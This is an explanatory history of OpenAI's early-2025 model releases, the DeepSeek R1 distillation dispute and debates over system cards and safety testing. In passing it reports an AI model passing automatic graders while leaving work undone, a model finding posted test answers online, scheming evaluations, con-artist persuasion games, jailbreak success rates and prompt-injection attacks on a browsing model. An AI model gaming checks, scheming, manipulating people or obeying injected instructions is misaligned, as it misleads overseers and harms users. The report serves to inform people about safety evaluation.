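# OpenAI's Model Releases from January to April 2025: o3-mini to o3 and GPT-4.1

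## January 2025: OpenAI's safety promises and the arrival of DeepSeek R1

Between 31 January and 16 April 2025, OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, released o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5, image generation in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The releases came fast, partly because of a new Chinese competitor, DeepSeek, and they set off a dispute over how much safety testing OpenAI was doing and how much of it the company made public. Following the dispute requires knowing a few terms and the safety promises OpenAI had made in the previous two years.

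Several of these systems are reasoning models. Unlike ordinary language models, they write out a long chain of thought before answering, trying approaches and checking steps. Developers produce this behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and the full version that December. Users saw only a summary of o1's reasoning. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI showed benchmark results for a successor, o3, without releasing it, and invited safety researchers to apply for early access.

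A system card is a developer's published report on a model's safety tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI had made two voluntary pledges that bear on such reports. At the White House in July 2023, it promised a public report for each significant new model release, but only for models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. The looser pledge it signed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 also concerns frontier models. Signatories agreed to be open about how they carry out their safety frameworks, except for sensitive commercial information, but did not agree to publish a report for every release. A model that did not advance the frontier could arguably fall outside both pledges. OpenAI described its own practice more broadly in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for the Paris summit that February. It stated that it "regularly publishes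 system cards for new frontier AI systems" and listed six, from the image generator DALL·E 3 to the web-browsing agent Operator.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the company's rules for releasing models. OpenAI tracked four kinds of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. For CBRN threats, Medium meant that a model gave real help to existing experts. High meant that it could enable someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create such a threat, or an expert to develop a new one. OpenAI rated every model before and after safeguards, and for the first rating it also tested versions tuned for the misuse in question. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was Medium or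 below, and develop it further only if that rating was High or below. A Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI replaced these rules in April 2025, a day before it released o3.

### R1 and the charge of copying

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; later revised), the company's paper on the model, reports that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. On the 2025 competition, whose problems appeared after R1's training, R1 solved 75% and o1 solved 80%. R1 also showed its full chain of thought.

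A week later, technology shares fell, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, nearly $600 billion, on 27 January. Investors had focused on a training cost of $5.6 million, which seemed to imply that building a frontier model no longer required heavy spending on chips. That figure came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model R1 was built on, and excluded the cost of prior research and experiments. OpenAI responded within eleven days of R1's release with o3-mini, which was cheaper than its predecessor and available to free users.

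R1 came without a safety report. The safety chapter in the revised paper uses benchmark results from April 2025, three months after the release. Guo and colleagues combined their test questions with jailbreaks from a set of 2,232, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. This raised R1's share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 85.9%, and o1's from 9.0% to 12.1%. DeepSeek's online service adds a filter that lowers R1's figure with jailbreaks to 4.3%, but anyone who runs the downloaded model has to build their own filter.

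By the end of January, the argument in the United States had shifted to whether R1 was DeepSeek's own work. OpenAI told reporters it had evidence of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites his remark and also reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other companies' software query its models. Press reports dated this to the autumn. Neither OpenAI, Microsoft nor Sacks published any proof that January, such as account records, sample prompts or a comparison of the two companies' outputs, so outsiders had to judge the claim from R1 itself and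 DeepSeek's description of how it was built.

### How distillation works

The model that learns is the student and the model it learns from is the teacher. In the classic form, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Take the text "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%, with the rest spread thinly over everything else. The student computes its own list for the same position, and training adjusts the student to bring its list closer to the teacher's. In symbols, training minimises

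−Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v, p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's. Even the wrong answers are informative here, because the student picks up that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Lyon.

The teacher's owner has those lists, but a paying customer gets the text, at best with probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. An outsider therefore sends the teacher many prompts, stores the answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to predict the remaining text token by token. The sum reduces to −log p_S(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote. Each position now carries much less information, so the outsider compensates by training on more text.

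Training small models on a stronger model's output works well, and some of the best public evidence comes from DeepSeek. Guo and colleagues generated 800,000 samples with R1 and trained several small open models on that text alone. One of them, built on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model reached only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. For a small model, learning from R1's output worked better than reinforcement learning and took far less compute.

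Most of those samples, however, contained R1's complete chains of thought. Nobody outside OpenAI could collect o1's complete chains of thought through the ordinary interface in 2024. DeepSeek could have gathered o1's final answers and summaries, or any amount of text from GPT-4o, which does not reason at length. This limits what copying could have contributed to R1.

### What reinforcement learning explains

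Before R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. It started from V3-Base, a model that had only been through pre-training, the first and largest stage of learning from text. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared each answer with the known solution, or ran its code against tests, and rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. The training signal for each answer, called its advantage, was calculated by subtracting the average reward of the 16 answers from its own reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. For example, if all 16 answers have the right format, and four are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers with positive advantages and less likely to produce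 those with negative ones.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 such steps. Its answers grew longer, and it began to stop and recheck its work. This loop used no text from a teacher. The finished R1 scored less than two points higher, so if the account is true, nearly all of R1's mathematical ability was present before DeepSeek added any written examples.

Copied material could still have entered R1 through its base model, V3-Base. Guo and colleagues write that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which it may have acquired knowledge indirectly, but they deny deliberately adding such data during the final phase of pre-training. The base model's training data matters because reinforcement learning builds on what the model can already do.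 DeepSeek's early attempts with two smaller models made no meaningful progress on the AIME, and the method worked only with models of at least 32 billion parameters. A base model that had absorbed many good worked solutions, whoever wrote them, would be easier to improve.

The paper tests this suspicion in one experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data could not have included o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's conventionally tuned version. This shows that long reasoning can emerge without exposure to o1. The experiment provides less evidence about the influence of GPT-4's answers, which had been widespread on the web since 2023, and the model's score was still far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

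ChatGPT's answers could also have entered R1's training through the fine-tuning that turned R1-Zero into R1. R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek fixed this by fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of R1-Zero's reasoning, which people and DeepSeek-V3 had cleaned up, and later on about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning samples that an intermediate version of R1 had generated. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing and factual questions, and some came from V3's fine-tuning data, whose origin the R1 paper describes in little detail. ChatGPT's answers could most easily have entered through this data. The stages after R1-Zero also made R1 pleasant to use, raising the score from 24.7 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test that compares a model's chat answers with a rival's. A final round of reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek's own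 reward models, supplied about 25 of those points. Copying could plausibly account for some of the quality of R1's chat answers, but it is a poor explanation for R1's mathematical ability.

The paper is also the closest DeepSeek has come to a public reply. In it, DeepSeek denies only that it deliberately used OpenAI's outputs in pre-training, which leaves out V3's fine-tuning data. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team added details about the kinds of training data in response to reviewers. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, called the review "a very welcome precedent". The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said in Science News' *A look under the hood of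 DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", letting others verify and improve the algorithms. However, DeepSeek has not released the training data, so others cannot search it for text written by ChatGPT.

Critics also mocked OpenAI for objecting to someone training on its outputs without permission, since it had built its own models on text and images from the web without asking most of the people who made them. The New York Times and a number of authors were already suing it over this. The legal grounds differ, because the newspaper and the authors rely on copyright, and OpenAI answers that training is fair use. OpenAI's own complaint rests on its terms of service, which forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models. Distillation itself is ordinary practice among AI companies, which use it on their own models. The charge of hypocrisy is a reasonable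 point about OpenAI's standing to complain, but it does not help settle what DeepSeek did.

### The accusation in 2026

OpenAI began raising its concerns privately shortly after R1 appeared, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences. By then the complaint was largely about the models that would follow R1. Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters, who saw the memo, explain distillation as having an established model judge the quality of a newer model's answers. This differs from copying text, and it would work even though o1 hides its reasoning, because a model can grade answers without revealing how it reasons. According to the R1 paper, DeepSeek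 graded answers with fixed rules and its own models.

Eleven days later OpenAI's rival Anthropic gave more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. DeepSeek accounted for a little over 150,000 of these exchanges, about 1% of the total and less than a fifth of the number of samples it had used to distil R1 into small models. Anthropic said it identified DeepSeek because the accounts shared payment methods and were used in coordination, and because request metadata led to specific researchers there. Some prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, and others asked it to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

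That last technique weakens the argument from o1's hidden reasoning. The model's reconstruction may differ from its original reasoning, but it is still usable as training text, and DeepSeek could have tried the same technique on OpenAI's models in 2024. However, Anthropic does not date DeepSeek's campaign or mention R1. It also has an interest in the matter, since it uses the episode to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which it has long supported.

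The US government took up the accusation in April. In written testimony for a House hearing on 16 April, Mahmood called R1 the product of the first widely publicised distillation attack and said DeepSeek had itself described using external data to improve R1. If he meant the R1 paper, his claim goes further than the paper's admission about answers that happened to be on the web. A week later a White House memo alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports the view of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy called the claim "pure slander". Writers at Lawfare doubted that the White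 House's plan would worry China's laboratories much.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most specific official accusation in September 2026. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, states that DeepSeek distilled US models to train R1 and V3, in organised campaigns going back to at least late 2024. They call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data obtained this way.

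The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek used, but at least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after the original R1's release on 20 January 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are even too recent for the period the agencies give, late 2024 to mid-2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025 and could have used the later models for those updates. For the original R1, that leaves GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps their smaller variants. The list does not include o1, the model whose abilities R1 matched. The section on DeepSeek gives no traffic volume or sample prompts.

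The advisory, Microsoft's observation and Anthropic's traces together make it likely that DeepSeek used American models' outputs on a large scale during 2025, and quite possible that the first R1's training data included text from GPT-4o. The public evidence still does not show that R1's reasoning came from OpenAI, and R1-Zero remains a good reason to think that most of it did not.

None of the six companies the agencies accused answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on the country's AI development. That month, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

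## February 2025: o3-mini, and deep research without a system card

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025. It had planned the launch before R1 appeared. On 17 January its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model was finished and would be out in a couple of weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025). Many still took the release as a reply to R1, as in Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025).

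o3-mini was cheap by OpenAI's standards. Developers paid $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That was 63% less than o1-mini, the small model it replaced, and 93% less than o1. It was also the first reasoning model OpenAI made available to free ChatGPT users. Developers could choose among three settings for how long the model reasoned. At the highest, it scored 83.6% on the 2024 AIME, according to OpenAI's launch post, *OpenAI o3-mini* (2025). DeepSeek had reported 79.8% for R1. ChatGPT used the middle setting by default, and OpenAI said the model roughly matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science at that setting.

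R1's influence is clearer in a change OpenAI made a week later. On 6 February it began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, in a form closer to R1's display, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Announces Updated 'Chain of Thought' for o3-mini* (2025). Users still saw a summary, which the model produces by reviewing its raw chain of thought, removing unsafe content and simplifying complex ideas, according to OpenAI's statement in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*. In an earlier question session with users, OpenAI had credited R1 with changing its mind about the display and said it was holding back the rest because of distillation by competitors, according to *o3 mini early days* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI.

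### What o3-mini's test scores meant

OpenAI published the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (2025) on the day of the release. It rated the model Medium for persuasion, CBRN and autonomy, and Low for cybersecurity. o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for autonomy, which covers a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself or speed up AI research on its own. OpenAI gave the same ratings before and after safeguards as a precaution.

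The autonomy rating rested largely on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems reported in real software projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. OpenAI ran 477 of these tasks in two setups. In the simpler one, called Agentless, o3-mini had five tries at each fix and scored 39%, which is the average success rate of its valid tries. It scored 61% with OpenAI's internal tools, which let it edit files and debug its work over many rounds.

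This is an example of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. How much of the gap the tools explain is uncertain, because the 61% came from a checkpoint, a version saved during training, that was not the one OpenAI released. OpenAI describes the difference between the two versions as slight. The choice of setup mattered a good deal for the rating, though. In the simpler setup o1 scored 48%, and OpenAI had rated o1 below Medium for autonomy. On that evidence alone o3-mini would have looked like the weaker programmer of the two. (OpenAI's launch post shows a third figure, 48.9%, with no description of the setup behind it.)

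In another test, OpenAI took code changes its engineers had made, restored the earlier code, and asked the model to make the same changes from a written description. o3-mini scored 0%. This time, OpenAI suspected poor instruction following and confusion over tools. The model kept calling a command-line tool that did not exist, even after repeated reminders to use Python, and the long exchanges that followed probably made its performance worse. The score is therefore weak evidence about whether o3-mini could have written the code.

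OpenAI calls all these results lower bounds. A pass shows that a model can do a task, while a failure shows only that it failed with those tools, those prompts and that many attempts. Somebody else may find a better setup, or train the model further. (Scores can also be too high. On some longer tasks o3-mini satisfied the automatic grader, but OpenAI's staff found on inspection that it had left major parts undone, and they did not count these as passes.)

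Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it was below High. Tests that give lower bounds can show that a model has reached a level, but not that it falls short of the next one. OpenAI kept o3-mini out of High for autonomy because it did poorly on tests of real machine learning research. Besides the 0%, it trailed the older o1-preview by more than ten points on a set of data science competitions. To address the general problem, OpenAI keeps watching how people use a model after release.

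### Deep research

On 2 February, two days after o3-mini, OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that takes a question, searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and returns a report with citations. At first only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it, for up to 100 questions a month. It ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI did not release as a standalone model until April.

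OpenAI trained the deep research model by reinforcement learning on research tasks. Some tasks had a known answer, others came with marking criteria, and a reasoning model graded the attempts. The model learned to search, click, scroll, read files, run Python code for calculations, and abandon unproductive lines of search. Google already had a product of the same name, but it collected its sources before writing the report, while OpenAI's model could decide what to look for next based on what it had just read.

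OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reported that, at launch, deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions across over 100 subjects, compared with 13.0% for o3-mini at its highest setting and 9.1% for o1. The comparison somewhat favors deep research because it could browse and run code. The exam was also built from questions that the models of the time got wrong, which makes any later model look better by comparison. On GAIA, a test of practical questions that often require browsing, deep research averaged 67.4% on a single attempt, above the previous best of 63.6%. OpenAI had found GAIA's answers widely leaked online and blocked several websites to keep the model from reading them.

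Users were impressed but had reservations. One user tried the tool on a subfield he knew well and judged about 90% of the result to be a coherent summary and 10% to be nonsense that a non-expert could not have spotted. OpenAI warned that the tool sometimes made up facts and often failed to convey uncertainty.

### The missing card

OpenAI launched deep research with no system card and no account of safety testing. In *We're in Deep Research* (2025), Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had just published a full card to show that o3-mini was safe to release, then shipped a product built on the stronger o3 without one. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had also not included deep research in its tests of o3-mini, although someone seeking to misuse one could use both. He thought deep research was probably safe, but outsiders had no way of knowing.

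Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI the previous October after years of policy work there, was troubled by the wording of the announcement. OpenAI had promised "even more rigorous testing" in the coming weeks, and said it would extend access if the safety checks continued to meet its standards. Brundage asked whether this meant that OpenAI had run only automated tests so far, and had not yet asked people to try to make the model misbehave. He agreed that releasing a model in stages was useful, but said this did not mean that "anything goes" as long as the price was $200 a month.

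OpenAI replied on 3 February in a note added to the announcement. It said it had carried out safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews on this early o3, rated it Medium, and done further tests on the risks of browsing. It said it would publish a system card when it extended access to the $20 Plus plan. Mowshowitz also learned that OpenAI tested models before any release, even a limited one, but considered itself bound to publish the results only once a model reached Plus users, free users or the API.

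The reply only partly answers Brundage's question. The system card later confirmed that testing had taken place before the launch, but it also described "further human probing and automated testing for select risks" before the wider release. OpenAI did not date each result, so readers cannot tell which ones it had on 2 February. If OpenAI's account is right, it followed the Preparedness Framework.

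Mowshowitz called the launch "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul pledges. The White House pledge is the stronger ground for complaint, and deep research was much more plausibly beyond the frontier than o3-mini, which had a card. OpenAI's distinction between Pro and Plus also has no obvious basis in the pledge. Anyone willing to pay $200 could use the tool, so it is hard to argue that the release was not public. OpenAI did not clearly breach the pledge, because the pledge set no deadline and the card appeared after 23 days. Mowshowitz still seems right about the spirit, because a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to rely on a product, and the first users had to decide without one.

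### What the card contained

OpenAI published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February and gave Plus users access to deep research the same day, at 10 questions a month, as Willison noted in his blog post *Deep research System Card* (2025). OpenAI rated deep research Medium in all four risk categories, and it was the company's first model to reach that level in cybersecurity.

Some of the new material was directly useful to Pro users, who had already been using the model to read unvetted web pages for three weeks. Web pages can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack a model that reads them, an attack known as prompt injection. In OpenAI's text-only tests, these attacks worked between 1.5% and 4.0% of the time on a version without the final safety training, and at most 0.5% of the time on the released version. With images, one type of attack still worked 2.6% of the time.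 OpenAI expected that real attacks would sometimes be more advanced than the ones it tested.

The card also describes how a model with web access can look up the answers to its tests, a problem that would affect the testing of every later model that can search. Developers normally guard against such contamination by keeping test questions out of the training data, but that does not help if the model finds the answers during the test. OpenAI saw this most clearly in its cybersecurity tests, which use contest puzzles where the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. People often post solutions after a contest, and the model sometimes found them.

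With 12 attempts at each puzzle, deep research solved 91% of the university-level ones with browsing and 55% without. To find out how much of the difference came from skill, OpenAI took the success rate of single attempts and excluded those in which the model had found hints or answers online. The university-level score with browsing fell from 56.8% to 39%, and the professional-level score from 29.6% to 17.7%. Both adjusted scores were within the margin of error of the scores without browsing, so web access had mostly supplied answers and had done little to improve the model's hacking ability.

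Deep research would have been rated Medium with or without the inflated scores. Without browsing, it still solved 55% of the university-level puzzles, compared with 21% for o3-mini. Even with every contaminated attempt counted, it stayed below OpenAI's threshold for High. OpenAI added that such puzzles imitate real attacks poorly, because the solver knows a weakness exists and gets a hint about where to start. It planned to block sites that carry test answers and to write more tests that it would never publish.

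Contamination was less of an issue in the autonomy evaluations. Deep research scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified with or without browsing. It also did better than any other model OpenAI tested at reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's engineers, the test on which o3-mini had scored zero. But it won at least a bronze medal in only 11% of the data science competitions, and OpenAI again concluded that the model lacked the open-ended research ability needed for a High rating.

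### "On the cusp"

In January, OpenAI wrote that o3-mini did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because this takes hands-on laboratory skills that the models could not yet replace. In the February card, it wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Such help would meet its definition of High, and OpenAI expected models to reach that level "in the near future".

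The scores behind this were mixed. A version without the final safety training got 62% on multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, well above the average human score. On a multiple-choice test of practical know-how, deep research scored around 70%, above a strong individual expert (63%) but below the experts' consensus answer (80%). It got 28% on questions about faulty laboratory procedures that required written answers, while the median scientist with a doctorate got 42%. Biosecurity experts who had limited use of the model thought it would not fully enable an average novice. The released version refused the most sensitive questions.

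The statement correctly predicted OpenAI's own ratings within five months. On 17 July 2025 the company launched ChatGPT agent, which gave deep research a visual browser. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for biological and chemical risk, and GPT-5's reasoning model received the same treatment in August. But OpenAI described the July decision as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The ratings show that OpenAI could no longer rule out the danger, a weaker claim than the one it had made in February.

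Better evidence on novices themselves came a year later. The few earlier hands-on studies were very small or covered only short tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, using independent assessors. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

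That counts against the February forecast, at least for models released in the few months after it. It isn't conclusive, because a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those the participants used. The models had become very good at answering questions about laboratory work, but this had not yet made a measurable difference to beginners doing that work. The result fits what OpenAI wrote about o3-mini in January better than what it wrote about deep research 25 days later.

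## GPT-4.5, image generation and GPT-4.1: a full safety report, an addendum and none

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, two days after publishing the deep research system card. It added an image generator to GPT-4o on 25 March and released GPT-4.1 on 14 April. None of the three is a reasoning model. OpenAI published a full system card for GPT-4.5 and covered the image generator in a 13-page addendum to an older card. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1.

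### GPT-4.5 and the bet on size

OpenAI improved its models mainly by training them to reason at length, as with o1 and o3-mini, or by enlarging pre-training, as with GPT-4.5. The compute needed for pre-training grows roughly with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, multiplied by the amount of text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, guessed in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* that OpenAI had used about ten times GPT-4's compute, with perhaps five times the parameters and twice the text.

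GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 71.4%, above GPT-4o's 53.6%, but the far cheaper o3-mini scored almost 80%. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had originally meant the model to be GPT-5. It improved on GPT-4 less than expected, which appears to be why OpenAI gave it a more modest name.

Size helped most with factual knowledge, which OpenAI measured with SimpleQA, a set of short, deliberately hard factual questions. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 61.8% for GPT-4o to 37.1% for GPT-4.5, while accuracy rose from 38.2% to 62.5%. The two rates add up to about 100% for each model, so both models attempted nearly every question. GPT-4.5 made fewer errors because it answered more questions correctly, and there is no sign in these figures that it had become better at declining questions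 it couldn't answer. Because the questions are so hard, 37.1% is a poor guide to how often the model made errors in everyday use.

OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.5's writing and conversational ability. The company's testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the kind of query. But in public polls that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran on writing samples, most people preferred a recent version of GPT-4o.

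Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's price. OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep such a large model in the API. On 14 April it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July, four and a half months after the release, because GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many important tasks at a much lower price. Lambert still thought GPT-4.5 was worth building. DeepSeek and others had found that reinforcement learning works better on larger models, so GPT-4.5 could be more valuable as a base for later reasoning models than as a product.

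### What OpenAI published about GPT-4.5

In the original GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) rated the model Medium for CBRN and persuasion and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Extra pre-training had done little to improve its hacking. With 12 attempts at each puzzle, GPT-4.5 solved 16% of the university-level hacking puzzles, far fewer than deep research. It matched deep research on the multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, as one might expect of a model whose strength was recall.

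GPT-4.5 stood out in persuasion. OpenAI had it play two games against GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, GPT-4.5 played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations, more often than any other model in the comparison. It did this by asking for very little ("Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would help me immensely"), but deep research still raised more money overall. In MakeMeSay, a model has to get GPT-4o to use a secret codeword, and loses if GPT-4o can guess the word afterwards. GPT-4.5 won 72% of these games, compared with 24% for deep research.

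The differences are large, but the victim in both games was another OpenAI language model. OpenAI acknowledged that influence over people also depends on how someone personalises and distributes a message and how often people see it, and was reconsidering how to test for this.

Two outside organisations tested the model and contributed to the card. Apollo Research tested for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goal, and placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1. METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, had seven days to test an earlier checkpoint. It estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes, meaning that the model completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR cautioned that testing a model only after training has finished gives limited assurance of its safety.

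The sentence that attracted the most attention was "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which OpenAI later removed. It appears in the original document, but Interconnects found that the updated version linked from the launch post no longer contained it. OpenAI justified the claim by writing that GPT-4.5 scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most Preparedness tests. But its launch post described the model as "at the frontier of what is possible in unsupervised learning", meaning pre-training. Lambert considered GPT-4.5 a frontier model and pointed out that it was the largest model the public had ever been able to use. The disagreement is mostly over whether "frontier" refers to ability or scale, and OpenAI used the word in both senses on the same day.

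### Images from inside the language model

Until March 2025, ChatGPT made pictures by calling a separate model, DALL·E 3. ChatGPT rewrote the user's request as a fuller description and sent it to DALL·E 3, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image that fits the description appears.

GPT-4o generates images autoregressively, much as a language model generates text. Each new element in the sequence depends on everything before it, including the conversation, any photographs the user has uploaded and any images the model has already made. The model can therefore alter a photograph, keep a character's appearance consistent across requests and write legible text in a picture. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) reports that the model can handle 10 to 20 distinct objects in one image, while other systems struggled with five to eight.

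These abilities made some older safeguards less useful. ChatGPT used to remove the names of public figures when it rewrote requests, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*. Removing a name offers little protection if a user can upload a photograph of the person.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes checks before and after an image is generated. The chat model can refuse a request. If it doesn't, classifiers examine the prompt and can stop the generation. Further classifiers and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content rules then check the finished image and can block it before the user sees it.

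To measure how well this worked, OpenAI turned thousands of attempts by outside testers to defeat the safeguards into an automated test. With the later checks alone, the system avoided prohibited output 95.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. Adding the chat model's refusals raised the first figure to 97.1% but also raised the second to 14.4%. On more realistic prompts, the full system refused fewer than 1% of permitted requests and let through prohibited output nearly 7% of the time. OpenAI drew those prompts from sensitive categories, so the 7% doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use.

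OpenAI had tried to prevent DALL·E from depicting any public figure. The new generator would depict adult public figures unless they opted out, although OpenAI still tried to block sexual, hateful and some violent images of them. It was stricter about other requests, refusing to edit realistic photographs of children or imitate the style of a living artist.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the looser rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang argued that staff at an AI company should not decide what other people may create, or who is important enough to deserve protection. Blanket refusals had also blocked harmless requests, such as making a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that the trait was offensive. The argument is persuasive for satire and education, but an opt-out protects only people who have heard of it,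 and they have to opt out themselves.

The rule on living artists did not prevent the most popular use of the tool, which was turning users' photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli. Users could name the studio instead of its Japanese director, Hayao Miyazaki, who is alive and, as Fortune (2025) noted, has spoken of his disdain for AI art.

On 31 March ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour, whereas its first million in 2022 had taken five days. OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) reports that over 130 million users created more than 700 million images in the first week. Even if only one in 100,000 were harmful, that would be more than 7,000 harmful images in a week. OpenAI attached metadata to each image to identify its origin, but screenshots don't preserve it.

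In a footnote to the addendum, OpenAI wrote that the launch had not triggered any Preparedness evaluations beyond those it ran for GPT-4o in 2024. Relying on the old results is easy to accept for autonomy or hacking but harder for persuasion, which OpenAI still tracked at the time, because realistic fake photographs are an obvious way to change what people believe. OpenAI did not explain why the old results were enough. It did publish the addendum on the day of the launch, with figures that critics could dispute.

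### GPT-4.1 and the missing card

OpenAI built GPT-4.1 for programming and at first offered it only through the API. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o and 38.0% for GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.1 score leaves out 23 problems that OpenAI could not run, and counting them as failures lowers it to 52.1%. The model could take in up to a million tokens at once, while GPT-4o was limited to 128,000. GPT-4.1 reliably found a single hidden fact in a million-token text but had difficulty telling several similar passages apart. It cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens.

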